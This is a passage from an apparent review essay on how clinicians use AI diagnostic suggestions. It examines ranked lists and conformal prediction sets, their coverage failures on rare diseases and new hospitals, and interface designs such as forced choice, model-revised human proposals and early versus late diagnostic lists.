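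Citing research on fault trees, they suggest that five named diagnoses make the advice look complete, so doctors stop considering others. That would explain why radiologists chose diagnoses from the list, but not why so many chose the first one. A simpler explanation may be that the four weaker alternatives made the first diagnosis look as though it had been fairly compared with others and found to fit best. In the eye case, the list correctly explained why lymphoma and sarcoma fitted less well than carcinoma, but this doesn't help if the answer is melanoma. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group that saw a shorter or unranked list.

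The rates also come from different cases, because the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, the unexplained diagnosis in five and the reasoned one in four. Some of the extra errors on the list may have been especially plausible, such as "metastatic carcinoma" for the woman who had a different kind of cancer that had spread. The rates include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. In the study by Harada and colleagues, 40% of the diagnoses written by unaided physicians matched a list that they had never seen and that lacked the right answer.

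#### How much of the gap came from the model

The step-by-step advice was correct in 16 cases, and the list's first diagnosis was correct in 13. So in at least three cases, radiologists given step-by-step advice saw the correct diagnosis while those given the list saw a wrong one at the top. Radiologists repeated the step-by-step advice's diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it was correct. They repeated the list's first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, so at most 20% to 37% of their answers in those cases could have been right.

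If those rates held in the three cases, accuracy in those cases differed between the two formats by roughly 54 to 74 percentage points. Averaged over 20 cases, that is 8 to 11 points, and the measured gap was 9.7. The reasoning format's whole advantage over the list could therefore come from a few cases in which GPT-4 happened to give a better answer, combined with the radiologists' readiness to accept whichever answer came first.

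Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the reasoning still did better. But they normally count a list as correct if any of its five diagnoses is right. If they did so here, the adjustment was incomplete, because it treated the three lists with the correct diagnosis in second place as equal to a correct single diagnosis.

The advantage disappeared in another check, which kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with a single unexplained diagnosis and 77.6% with no advice. Given the group sizes, these percentages fit a subset of eight cases, or possibly sixteen. The researchers point out that this check removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

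With accuracy this high, the model was probably right in nearly all of the remaining cases. The check therefore contains few model errors, if any, and can't show whether reasoning protects radiologists from them. It does show that a list can work well when the advice is good. In those cases the list raised accuracy by 18 points, about as much as the reasoning did, and its four wrong alternatives don't seem to have confused anyone.

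A third analysis makes the list look worse than it probably was. After adjusting for the time radiologists took and the length of the advice and of their answers, the researchers found that the list lowered accuracy by 4.8 points compared with no advice. But length depends heavily on format. The lists averaged 209 words, the reasoned advice 189 and the single diagnoses 63, while the control group had no advice to read. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the difference the experiment was designed to measure.

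A fairer comparison would present the same diagnoses, right or wrong, in each format. In the eye case, for example, every group could see "metastatic carcinoma", either alone, with reasoning or at the top of a list. Any difference in how often radiologists thought of melanoma would then come from the format. It would also help to vary whether the list includes melanoma in second place, because the remedy depends on whether doctors more often overlook the second diagnosis or get a list that lacks the right one. A designer can address the first problem by changing how the list looks. The second requires a better list or a doctor who looks beyond it.

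### No clinical trial of forced choice

All of these clinicians could give an answer the model hadn't suggested. So could the 37 health professionals in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, who typed their own diagnosis for each skin condition before they saw the model's top three. No trial seems to have required clinicians to choose from a set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's finding that people do better when they can't answer outside the set is still based on online participants looking at noisy pictures.

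There is also little clinical evidence on conformal sets. The lists in these studies came from rankings or language models, and none had a coverage guarantee. Medical papers on conformal prediction usually measure how often the sets contain the correct label, without testing how doctors use them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of methods for retinal screening, warns that reaching the coverage target does not by itself show that the sets are clinically useful. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) calls for randomised trials in which novice and expert radiologists work with and without the system. Such trials would show whether the sets help, but would need another group to test whether forced choice is better than an open interface.

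The figures from Harada and colleagues give a rough idea of the coverage that forced choice would need. With the list in front of them, physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 15.9% of the cases where it was listed, and found it in 30.7% of the cases where it wasn't. Forced choice would remove all of the second group's successes. In return, it could at best correct all of the first group's errors. The break-even point is the coverage at which

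coverage × 15.9% = (1 − coverage) × 30.7%,

which is about 66%. If forced choice corrected only half of the errors, the break-even coverage would rise to about 79%. A well-calibrated conformal set could exceed either figure. But these physicians had two minutes per case and only a written history, and doctors who can examine the patient and order tests would probably find more of the missing diagnoses, which would raise the coverage needed.

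## Evidence from clinics and medical datasets on missing answers

Forced choice would need a list that contains the correct diagnosis in at least 66% of cases, according to a rough estimate from the trial by Harada and colleagues. In routine use at a Japanese community hospital, a list of ten diagnoses contained the correct one in only half of cases.

### A clinic where half the lists were wrong

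*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the records of 146 adults who had an unplanned admission within 14 days of visiting a hospital's internal medicine clinic. In the waiting room, each patient had used a tablet to answer about 20 questions from a system called AI Monshin. The doctor saw a summary of the answers and the system's ten most likely diagnoses, but could make a diagnosis that wasn't on the list.

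The reviewers confirmed a final diagnosis for 138 patients. They also judged from the records whether the doctor had made a diagnostic error at the first visit.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Diagnostic errors |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 69 | 5 (7.2%) |
| Missing from the list | 69 | 11 (15.9%) |

Errors were about twice as common when the list lacked the diagnosis, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this comparison, but the abstract, results and table of individual cases match the figures here.

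Even a significant difference wouldn't show that incomplete lists cause errors, because the patients whose diagnosis the system misses may also be harder for doctors to diagnose. In the trial by Harada and colleagues, physicians who never saw the list were wrong in 27% of the cases where it included the correct diagnosis and 61% of the cases where it didn't. The ratio of these error rates is also a little over two, and the list can't have caused it. The hospital study had no comparison group without the system, and its records don't show what each doctor would have diagnosed without the list. It also included only patients who ended up in hospital, so it left out anyone a doctor treated successfully at home.

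In three of the 11 errors with an incomplete list, the doctor's wrong diagnosis was on the list. One of these patients had a blood clot in the lung, which the list omitted, and the doctor diagnosed heart failure, which was tenth on the list. (Kawamura and colleagues count four such errors, but in the fourth the correct diagnosis was first on the list.) In the other eight, the doctor's first diagnosis was either unknown or not on the list, so copying from the list can't explain them, though the list could still have distracted the doctor in some other way. The most common problem across all 16 errors was a failure to order the right tests.

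Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the system reduced errors overall, because the error rate in their study was 11.0%, compared with 13.7% and 20.9% in two earlier studies of similar patients. This evidence is weak because the hospitals differed and the margin of error for the 11.0% rate is 6.4% to 17.2%.

The study is more informative about forced choice. The reviewers found no diagnostic error in 58 of the 69 cases where the list lacked the final diagnosis. A screen that accepted only the ten listed options would have excluded the correct diagnosis in all 69 cases.

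### When the model's first answer is wrong

Medical datasets with known diagnoses let researchers count missing answers in far more cases. But these studies have no human readers, so they measure how often the answer set includes the correct diagnosis, not what people decide.

One common measure is how often the set includes the correct label when the model's first choice is wrong. The 79.7% in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* combines results from four tasks, each with only three or four possible labels. As a rough benchmark, the last column here shows how often the set would have included the correct label if the model had randomly chosen the labels after its first.

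| Task | Possible labels | Average set length | First choice correct | Correct label kept when first choice was wrong | Kept by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 4 | 2.00 | 64.1% | 72.6% | 33% |
| Genetic damage in breast cancer | 3 | 1.99 | 59.6% | 75.7% | 49% |
| Lung tumour site | 3 | 2.51 | 44.4% | 84.8% | 75% |
| Lung biopsy site | 3 | 2.55 | 45.6% | 87.3% | 78% |

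The lung tasks have the highest figures, but these are the least impressive because the sets usually listed two or all three of the possible labels. The chance benchmark is probably a little low, since sets tend to be longer when the model is wrong. Even so, the breast cancer results are well above chance.

The measure also follows almost entirely from two other numbers. If every set includes the model's first choice, then

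share kept = (coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the first choice is correct. Suppose two models both have 90% coverage over 1,000 patients. One is 50% accurate, so it makes 500 errors and its sets keep the correct label in 400 of them, or 80%. The other is 85% accurate, so it makes 150 errors and its sets keep the correct label in 50, or 33%. The weaker model looks much better on this measure, although both omit the correct label for 100 patients.

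The study also dropped any label that made up less than 8% of cases, so its figures don't cover rare conditions.

*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports that a conformal method marked as uncertain 112 of the 129 errors a lymphoma model made on an outside group of 789 samples. This could be very useful for deciding which cases an expert should review, depending on how many of the model's 660 correct answers the method also marked.

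### Labels that no expert would choose

A set can contain the correct label and still mislead people with its other labels. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal sets with the opinions of four experts on 438 small images from cervical smears. The experts chose from 11 options, which the researchers later reduced to four categories: normal, low-grade change, high-grade change and artefact.

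With a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the conformal method. But only 18% to 34% of the sets matched the full range of labels the four experts had given. On average, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones no expert had chosen. The sets also left out 21% to 32% of the labels that at least one expert had chosen.

An exact match is a strict test because the experts showed only fair agreement with one another, and a fifth expert might have chosen some of the labels that the first four rejected. The extra labels still matter because a doctor may assume that everything in a set with "95% coverage" is plausible, an assumption Hagos and colleagues warn against.

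Shorter sets contain fewer implausible labels but omit more correct ones. When the researchers lowered the coverage target to 85%, one method produced sets in which 87% to 88% of labels had some expert support, but its coverage was only 75% to 79%.

### A rare disease behind a good average

Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and the answer sets contain the correct diagnosis for 16 of those 40 and for 934 of the other 960. Coverage is 95% overall but only 40% for the rare disease. The overall figure doesn't show this failure because patients with common conditions far outnumber those with the rare disease.

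Gaps this large occur in real data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) tested conformal prediction on drug-discovery datasets with a target coverage of 90%. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage of the rarer class fell to 64.8% for predicting whether a molecule enters the brain, 38.9% for one kind of toxicity and 4.2% for toxicity in clinical trials. The same arithmetic applies to predictions about patients, although these predictions were about molecules.

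The medical examples are less extreme. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), a model for oral cancer images had 80.3% coverage overall and 58.8% for a minority class. The minority-class figure is imprecise, since it corresponds to 20 of only 34 cases. On pneumonia images in *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, coverage was 90.0% overall, 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other. In the skin-lesion dataset that Mehrtens and colleagues examined, only one of the seven diagnoses, ordinary moles, had coverage above the target.

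The standard solution is to calculate a separate cut-off for each disease from past patients who had it. In the drug-discovery data, this brought the rare classes back to the target with only modestly longer sets. It works less well when there are few past cases. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a class needs at least 1/α − 1 cases to get a usable cut-off, which is 19 for a 95% target. With fewer, the method has to include the diagnosis in every patient's set regardless of its score, so ten such diseases would add ten diagnoses even to the set for a patient with an obvious mole.

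Cut-offs are unstable for classes with just over the minimum number of calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that separate cut-offs for rare classes are often so noisy that the sets become far too long. One compromise is to pool classes with similar scores and give each pool a shared cut-off. Another, in *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), is to predict a cut-off for classes with no calibration cases. This method has to shrink the predicted correction, because applying it in full does harm, and it guarantees only average coverage.

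Longer fixed-length lists aren't a good solution either. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, a study of spinal canal narrowing, top-*k* lists with a 95% coverage target reached 100% by listing all four grades for every patient.

### Comparing groups of patients

Averages can also hide differences between patient groups, though it is harder to find out whether this happens in real systems. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* compared skin-lesion sets by age, sex and ethnicity, with an 80% target. Its main measure was how often the correct diagnosis was one of the two most probable in the set. In a dataset of mostly white patients, this share was 80% to 100% for both sexes and all three age groups, depending on the diagnosis. In a dataset of Asian patients, it was roughly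 70% to 90%.

The difference can't be attributed to ethnicity, because the Asian dataset had 12 possible diagnoses and the other had eight, and different hospitals collected the images. The Asian dataset also didn't record age or sex, so nobody could compare older women, for example, across the two. The paper doesn't report coverage for each patient group, although a set could also have listed the correct diagnosis third or fourth.

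Averages hide differences between individual cases. For one lesion, the model's top answer was basal cell carcinoma at 43.9%, but the set also included the correct diagnosis, squamous cell carcinoma, at 42.5%. A doctor who saw both would know to look more closely. Another lesion was a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth that made up only about 1% of the images. Its set included two cancers and a precancerous condition but not dermatofibroma, an omission that could also lead to unnecessary treatment.

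Separate cut-offs for patient groups require even more data than separate cut-offs for diseases. Seven diagnoses, two sexes and three age bands make 42 combinations. If each combination required 1,000 past cases, a hospital would need 42,000 confirmed diagnoses, about four times the number of images in HAM10000, a standard skin-lesion collection. Mehrtens and colleagues mention that anyone with that much data might do better to use it to improve the model. Equal coverage may also be the wrong aim, since it widened the gaps in people's accuracy in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues.

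### An unlucky calibration sample

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for any number of past cases, which makes it attractive in medicine, where data are often scarce. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the guarantee gives hospitals a false sense of safety. It holds on average over many possible calibration samples, as if the hospital collected a new one before each round of use. But a hospital would probably calibrate once and use the same cut-off for thousands of patients, so an unlucky sample would mean low coverage for all of them.

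In a test on images of nine types of colon tissue, the target was 90% coverage. When calibration used ten images, 19% of the ten-image samples gave a cut-off with less than 85% coverage. The problem disappeared when calibration used 200 images.

A calculation explains the 19%. With ten past cases and a 90% target, the position of the cut-off is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores are in the lowest 85% of the scores the model would produce over many patients. The probability of that is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%.

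A 95% target needs at least 19 past cases for a usable cut-off. With 19 cases, the chance that true coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. With 100, it is about 2.4%.

This makes calibrating each disease separately riskier than it looks. Suppose a hospital does this for seven diseases, with 19 past cases for each. Each disease has a 13.5% chance of coverage below 90%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of the seven falls below it. The hospital would need to collect more cases to find out which diseases were affected.

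The obvious remedy is a larger sample. Another is to ask for a different guarantee, such as 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% for the sample the hospital actually has. If the cut-off is the highest score of 29 past cases, the chance of coverage below 90% is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, which meets that guarantee. The sets will usually be longer than 90% coverage requires, because their average coverage is about 97%. Kladny and colleagues say that such guarantees are useful only with very large samples, though they exempt some related methods from their critique. That seems too pessimistic for a designer who can accept longer sets.

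### A new hospital or a new camera

A large calibration sample doesn't help if the new patients differ from the old ones. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained models to grade diabetic damage to the retina on a five-grade scale. They calibrated the models' answer sets on photographs from one Indian eye hospital, then tested them on photographs from another Indian clinic and from a third collection, Messidor-2. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, calibrated on close-up images of skin lesions and tested on smartphone photographs.

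| System and new data | Target | Coverage on familiar data | Coverage on new data | Average set length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet-50 model, second clinic | 95% | 97.8% | 90.7% | 2.03, then 2.89 |
| Retina, EfficientNet model, second clinic | 90% | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.36, then 1.65 |
| Retina, transformer model, Messidor-2 | 90% | 92.0% | 63.2% | – |
| Skin lesions, smartphone photographs | 90% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 1.56, then 1.89 |

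In the studies that report set length, the sets became longer on the new data, which reflected some of the difficulty, but they didn't grow enough to maintain coverage.

Coverage at the second eye clinic was lowest for severe disease, the fourth of the five grades. The ResNet-50 model's coverage was 90.7% overall but 75.0% for severe disease, and the EfficientNet model's coverage of severe disease was 43.1%. With the EfficientNet model, a forced-choice interface would have guaranteed the wrong grade for more than half of the patients with severe disease. Severe disease made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of those at the second clinic, so a failure that barely changed the first hospital's average affected many more patients at the second.

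Hasan and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring each set to be an unbroken run of grades. A set containing moderate and the most advanced disease, for example, also had to include severe disease. This raised the ResNet-50 model's coverage of severe disease from 75.0% to 94.5%, while the average set grew only from 2.89 to 3.03 grades. The rule helps grades in the middle of the scale, which often lie between two others in the set. It didn't help with the most advanced grade. On Messidor-2, the transformer model's overall coverage rose only to 67.6%.

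In the skin-lesion result, basal cell carcinoma rose from 5% of cases to 61%, but this change in the mix of diseases can't by itself explain why coverage fell to 84.2%. Shakir and colleagues had calibrated each diagnosis separately, so if each one had kept its 90% coverage, the average would have stayed at 90% whatever the mix. The fall therefore suggests that lesions with the same diagnosis looked different in smartphone photographs, in ways that affected the model's output. Some of the fall could be chance, because coverage varied by about five percentage points between five trained versions of the model.

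Statistical corrections for differences between patient groups don't always work. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods had a coverage target of 95%, but their sets included the correct subtype for only 78% to 85% of patients in a new group. The version that adjusted for differences between the groups did no better than the same method without the adjustment. Nearly all of the sets contained a single subtype, so a doctor limited to them would rarely have had a choice.

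Set length is also an unreliable sign that a case falls outside a model's labels. When Hagos and colleagues gave their cervical models images of bone marrow, for which none of the diagnostic labels could be correct, only one of the three models produced longer sets.

Recalibrating at the new site is more dependable. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three clinics and found that coverage fell below the target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from those two restored it. However, each new site would need its own labelled images, and if the model is less accurate there, recalibrating makes the answer sets longer.

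## Designs that limit the harm of a missing answer

Recalibration can restore coverage, but some sets will still omit the correct answer. Designers can reduce the resulting harm by changing the length of the set, whether the person or the model answers first, or how people can choose an answer outside the set. They can also prevent the system from labeling its advice as safe when there is too little evidence.

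| Design | What it changes | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the cut-off from people's decisions | Length | Simulation with recorded answers only |
| Model revises a set that the person proposes | Order | Simulation with recorded or artificial proposals only |
| The same over several rounds | Order | Simulation, and an online study with 50 people |
| List before or after the doctor's own diagnosis | Order | Trials with doctors |
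| "Other" button | Exit | Experiments with online participants |
| All options when the set is empty | Exit | Part of one online study, with no comparison group |
| Probability beside each answer | Display | Experiments with online participants and clinicians |
| Certifying or refusing safety claims | Refusal | Calculations on past images only |

### Learning the cut-off while people work

A designer can use people's unaided answers to choose a cut-off, with either a model of how people choose or a limit on harm. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed counterfactual successive elimination, a method that learns the cut-off from the decisions people make with the system.

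With 120 past cases for calibration, there are 120 possible cut-offs, and testing them one at a time would be slow. The method gets more out of each decision because the sets are nested, so a stricter cut-off only ever removes answers. Suppose a patient has a melanoma, which the model ranks second. The system shows four diagnoses, and the doctor correctly chooses melanoma. This one choice also reveals what would have happened with other sets:

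- With only the top diagnosis on the screen, the doctor would have been wrong, because forced choice would have excluded melanoma.
- With two or three diagnoses, the doctor would have been right, if the untestable form of the monotonicity assumption holds.
- With five or more, the result remains unknown.

If the doctor had wrongly chosen "mole" from the four, the same assumption implies that the doctor would also have chosen wrongly from longer sets. If the four had left out the correct diagnosis, every shorter set would have too.

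The algorithm starts with the middle cut-off, so one decision settles the result for about half of the cut-offs. It then uses the middle of the remaining cut-offs for the next patient's set, and so on. A full pass over 120 cut-offs takes about seven decisions instead of 120. After each pass, the algorithm drops any cut-off whose accuracy is clearly lower than another's.

Regret measures the cost of learning. It is the expected number of correct answers lost by not using the best cut-off from the start. After *t* decisions out of a planned *T*, with *m* cut-offs, the method's regret is at most of the order of

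√(*t* × log *m* × log *T*),

while the bound for ordinary successive elimination is of the order of √(*m* × *t* × log *T*). Going from 120 cut-offs to 1,000 therefore multiplies the ordinary bound by 2.9 and the new one by only 1.2.

The researchers tested the method by replaying answers from their image study in 30 simulated runs of 1,080 decisions each. The versions that used the monotonicity assumption had the lowest regret. The best was counterfactual UCB1, which always tries the cut-off with the highest plausible accuracy, though nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

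The elimination rule is very cautious. In a run of 1,080 decisions, it needs 56 results for each cut-off before it can drop even one that always fails in favour of one that always succeeds. Ordinary elimination collects only nine results per cut-off, so it can't drop any. The counterfactual version collects about 150, but it would need well over 100,000 decisions to separate two cut-offs whose accuracy differs by five percentage points. A hospital would have to use the best estimate so far.

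Live use would also put the first patients at risk. The middle cut-off has an error rate of about 50%, so the first sets would omit the correct diagnosis about half the time. Some of these sets would be empty, however, and the doctor would then see every option. A hospital could avoid most of this risk by starting only with cut-offs that meet a limit on harm. The hospital would also need to learn the correct diagnosis reasonably soon after each decision. The method doesn't carry over directly to an open interface, because a doctor using one might still find an answer that the set omits.

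### The person proposes and the model revises

The researchers behind *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* reverse the usual order. The doctor first writes down a set of plausible diagnoses, and the model then removes some and adds others. The final set has to meet two guarantees:

- If the doctor's set contains the correct diagnosis, the final set omits it with probability at most ε.
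- If the doctor's set omits the correct diagnosis, the final set contains it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The shortest sets that meet both guarantees use two cut-offs on the probability of each diagnosis, one for keeping the doctor's suggestions and one for adding new ones. The designer finds these cut-offs by dividing past cases by whether the doctor's suggestions included the correct diagnosis, then running the usual conformal procedure on each group.

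Suppose the final set keeps any diagnosis the doctor proposes if the model gives it a probability of at least 3%, and adds any other diagnosis the model gives at least 28%. For lesion B, the model gives mole 34%, melanoma 30%, benign keratosis 27% and basal cell carcinoma 4%. A doctor who has heard that the lesion bled proposes mole and basal cell carcinoma. The final set keeps both and adds melanoma. The ordinary conformal set for this lesion contained mole, melanoma and keratosis, but not basal cell carcinoma.

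This design can reduce harm even with lower coverage. Suppose the doctor who is right in 760 of 1,000 cases when working alone proposes one diagnosis for each case. With ε at 1% and a recovery rate of 70%, the final sets drop about 8 of the 760 correct diagnoses and add the correct one in 168 of the other 240 cases. Coverage is then 92%, compared with 95% for the conformal sets in the earlier example, but those conformal sets excluded 30 diagnoses that the doctor would have got right alone.

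The researchers tested the method on the noisy photographs in 16 classes and on artificial patient records, with these results:

| Source of the proposed set | Proposed set | Final set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, most common human answer | 72.5% coverage, 1 label | 88.2%, 1.36 labels | 88.3%, 1.48 labels |
| Photographs, two most common human answers | 80.1%, 2 labels | 90.2%, 1.49 labels | 90.7%, 1.65 labels |
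| Patient records, revised by GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 labels | 93%, 1.65 labels | 93%, 1.95 labels |
| Patient records, revised by the weaker GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 labels | 93%, 3.14 labels | 90%, 9.12 labels |

(For the photographs here, ε was 5% and the recovery rate 70%. The paper's table labels the 70% as δ, but the coverage figures fit only if it is the recovery rate, 1 − δ.)

With a strong model, the human proposals shortened the sets only slightly compared with the model alone. The proposals were also not very realistic, because those for the photographs combined several people's answers and those for the patients came from a rule-based diagnostic program. Nobody chose an answer from the final sets, so these results don't show whether decisions would improve.

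The second cut-off is hard to set for a very good doctor. If a specialist's proposals miss the correct diagnosis in 5% of cases, only 50 of 1,000 past cases are useful for learning what to add.

Doctors may also change what they propose once they know the model. One who expects the model to add the obvious diagnoses might stop writing them down, and the old cut-offs would no longer fit. The researchers therefore also give a version that adjusts the cut-offs after each case. The rule for keeping diagnoses becomes more lenient when the final set omits a correct diagnosis that the doctor proposed, and slightly stricter when the set retains it. The error rates approach their targets over time however the doctor behaves, but they are long-run averages, so many of the failures could still fall in the same month.

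### Several rounds of revision

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* extends the idea to a conversation. In each round, the person gives a set of answers and a message, and the model replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop.

In a conversation, the designer has to define which correct answers the model must preserve. The rule could cover any answer in the person's latest set, only answers the person has kept for two rounds, or every answer the person has proposed. Under the first rule, if a doctor's second set contains the correct diagnosis, melanoma, and the model's reply omits it, the whole case counts as a harm error, even if melanoma returns in the third round.

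The system adjusts its cut-offs between cases. After *T* cases, the share with a harm error is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (η*T*),

where η is the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the second term is about two percentage points. The same bound applies to failures to recover an answer that the person missed. Unlike the guarantees for a single round, these limits are shares of all cases, including those to which the rule doesn't apply.

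The researchers first used language models to simulate both sides. The simulated human saw a patient's age, sex and a few symptoms, while the other model saw different evidence. When the researchers allowed more harm errors, the simulated human abandoned more correct diagnoses. This is one of the few tests in which the two sides had different information, but it involved no people.

In the online study, 50 people each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second and gave a range of three whole numbers, such as 11 to 13. An assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a noisier version of the image and replied with its own set. People then looked again for half a second, revised their range, saw a second reply and gave a final range. They didn't have to choose from the model's set.

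With one version of the assistant, people whose first range was correct abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the assistant made no harm error, and 35.3% of the time when it made one. With another version, people who started with a wrong range ended with a correct one 35.8% of the time when the assistant's set included the true count, and 6.4% of the time when it didn't.

The images may explain part of these gaps, since people and models probably both do worse on the most cluttered ones. Random assignment to three versions of the assistant provides better evidence. People abandoned correct ranges more often with a harm target of 30% than with one of 5%, and recovered from mistakes more often when the assistant's sets had to include the true count more reliably. But the guarantee covers only the assistant's sets. Even when the set included the true count, almost two-thirds of the people who had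 started with a wrong range did not end with a correct one.

### A list before or after the first diagnosis

These designs ask for the person's answer first, but trials with general practitioners (GPs) suggest that a list is more useful at the start. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, randomly assigned 297 GPs in England to three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for information online. One group read a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. Another asked their questions and gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of the possibilities that their questions hadn't ruled out, and could change their answer. The third group had no list.

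GPs who saw the early list were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the late list and 63% for those who saw no list. Only the gain from the early list was statistically significant. The full lists averaged 17 diagnoses in random order, and the early list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds.

The researchers' explanation is that doctors think of a few diagnoses within seconds, and these guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A doctor who sees the list later has already made up their mind and would have to change it. Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues repeated the trial with 150 doctors in Greece (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, 2015). The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.67 times as high with the early list as with none, and doctors with the late list rarely changed their first diagnosis.

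A more realistic test used actors as patients. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, found that 34 GPs made the correct diagnosis in 49.5% of consultations without an early list and 58.3% with one. Consultations lasted 13.7 minutes on average without the list and 14.4 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The session with the list always came second, so practice could have helped, although accuracy didn't clearly improve during either session.

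In the British trial, the source list included the correct diagnosis for every patient, and the Greek trial used the same materials. These trials therefore show the benefit of an early reminder but not the harm of one that omits the correct diagnosis. If an omission lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, as it seemed to in the trial by Harada and colleagues, and a list with the correct diagnosis raised it by six, early lists would be worthwhile only if they contained the correct diagnosis at least 57% of the time.

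Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, got the opposite result on timing. They gave 16 written cases to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians. Everyone first listed possible diagnoses from the patient's basic details and main complaint. Half then used Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, before reading the rest of the case. The others read the whole case, revised their list and only then used Isabel. The table shows how often a participant's list contained the correct diagnosis:

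| Participants | Whole case, before using Isabel | Isabel early, then whole case | Whole case, then Isabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| All | 21% | 25% | 30% |

The first and last columns show the same people before and after using Isabel. The middle column shows the other group, so its comparison with the first is rougher. Still, early use seems to have added nothing for practising physicians, while late use added five percentage points.

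The results of the two sets of trials may differ because the early lists differed in quality. Kostopoulou and colleagues built theirs from the patient's record as well as the complaint, and two GPs checked it. In the Canadian study, participants consulted Isabel when they knew very little about the patient. The scoring also differed, because participants in the Canadian study could add a diagnosis without giving up their own, whereas the British GPs had to replace their single diagnosis to benefit from a late list.

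An independent first answer also protects the doctor only if it is likely to be right. After reading just the main complaint, participants in the Canadian study listed the correct diagnosis only 11% or 12% of the time, so a system that kept their suggestions would rarely have preserved the correct one. An independent answer is much more valuable after the doctor has examined the patient, but waiting until then to show the system's list means it can't influence the examination.

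Whether doctors should see the list before or after writing their own diagnoses may depend on their experience. In the trial by Harada and colleagues, interns filled 94% of the spaces on their answer sheets when they had the list and 83% when they didn't, while residents and attending physicians filled more than 90% either way. A list may therefore help beginners who run out of ideas, while experienced doctors might do better to write their own diagnoses first. A trial could test this in both groups by varying the order and whether the list contains the correct diagnosis.

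### Ways out of the set

The simplest way to let a doctor choose a diagnosis outside the set is an "Other" button, preferably one that opens a menu of the remaining diagnoses so that the doctor doesn't have to recall the missing one.

Another design automatically restores all options when the set is empty, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did. This has almost no downside, but it helps only when the model's confidence is low. If a model gives "mole" a probability of 88% when the lesion is a melanoma, the set contains "mole" and the other options are not restored. Adaptive prediction sets that always include the model's first choice are never empty, so a designer who uses them needs some other trigger.

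The system could also restore all options for unfamiliar cases, such as a photograph from a new kind of camera. But it would need a reliable way to recognise these cases, and the length of the answer set isn't reliable enough.

#### Showing how likely the missing answers are

The display can show the doctor how likely it is that the correct answer is missing. A figure based on overall coverage is the same for every patient, such as 10% with a 90% target. Adding up the model's probabilities for the unlisted diagnoses gives a separate figure for each case. For lesion B, the three listed diagnoses add up to 91%, so the screen could show "Other, 9%".

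Such a figure would spare the doctor from guessing how much probability to leave for the unlisted diagnoses, which people in the fault-tree experiments did badly. But it is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, which may be wrong at a new hospital. Cresswell and colleagues told people the overall coverage but didn't test a display without it, so the effect of showing it is unknown.

A display can also show a probability beside every diagnosis. Listing all seven skin diagnoses avoids the certain errors that occur when a doctor must choose from a set that omits the right one, though a doctor may still ignore a diagnosis shown at 4%. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested displays of this kind with clinicians. Good probabilities made clinicians more accurate, and the least experienced gained the most. Faulty probabilities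 misled clinicians at every level, including experts, so listing every diagnosis doesn't protect them when a wrong one is given a high probability.

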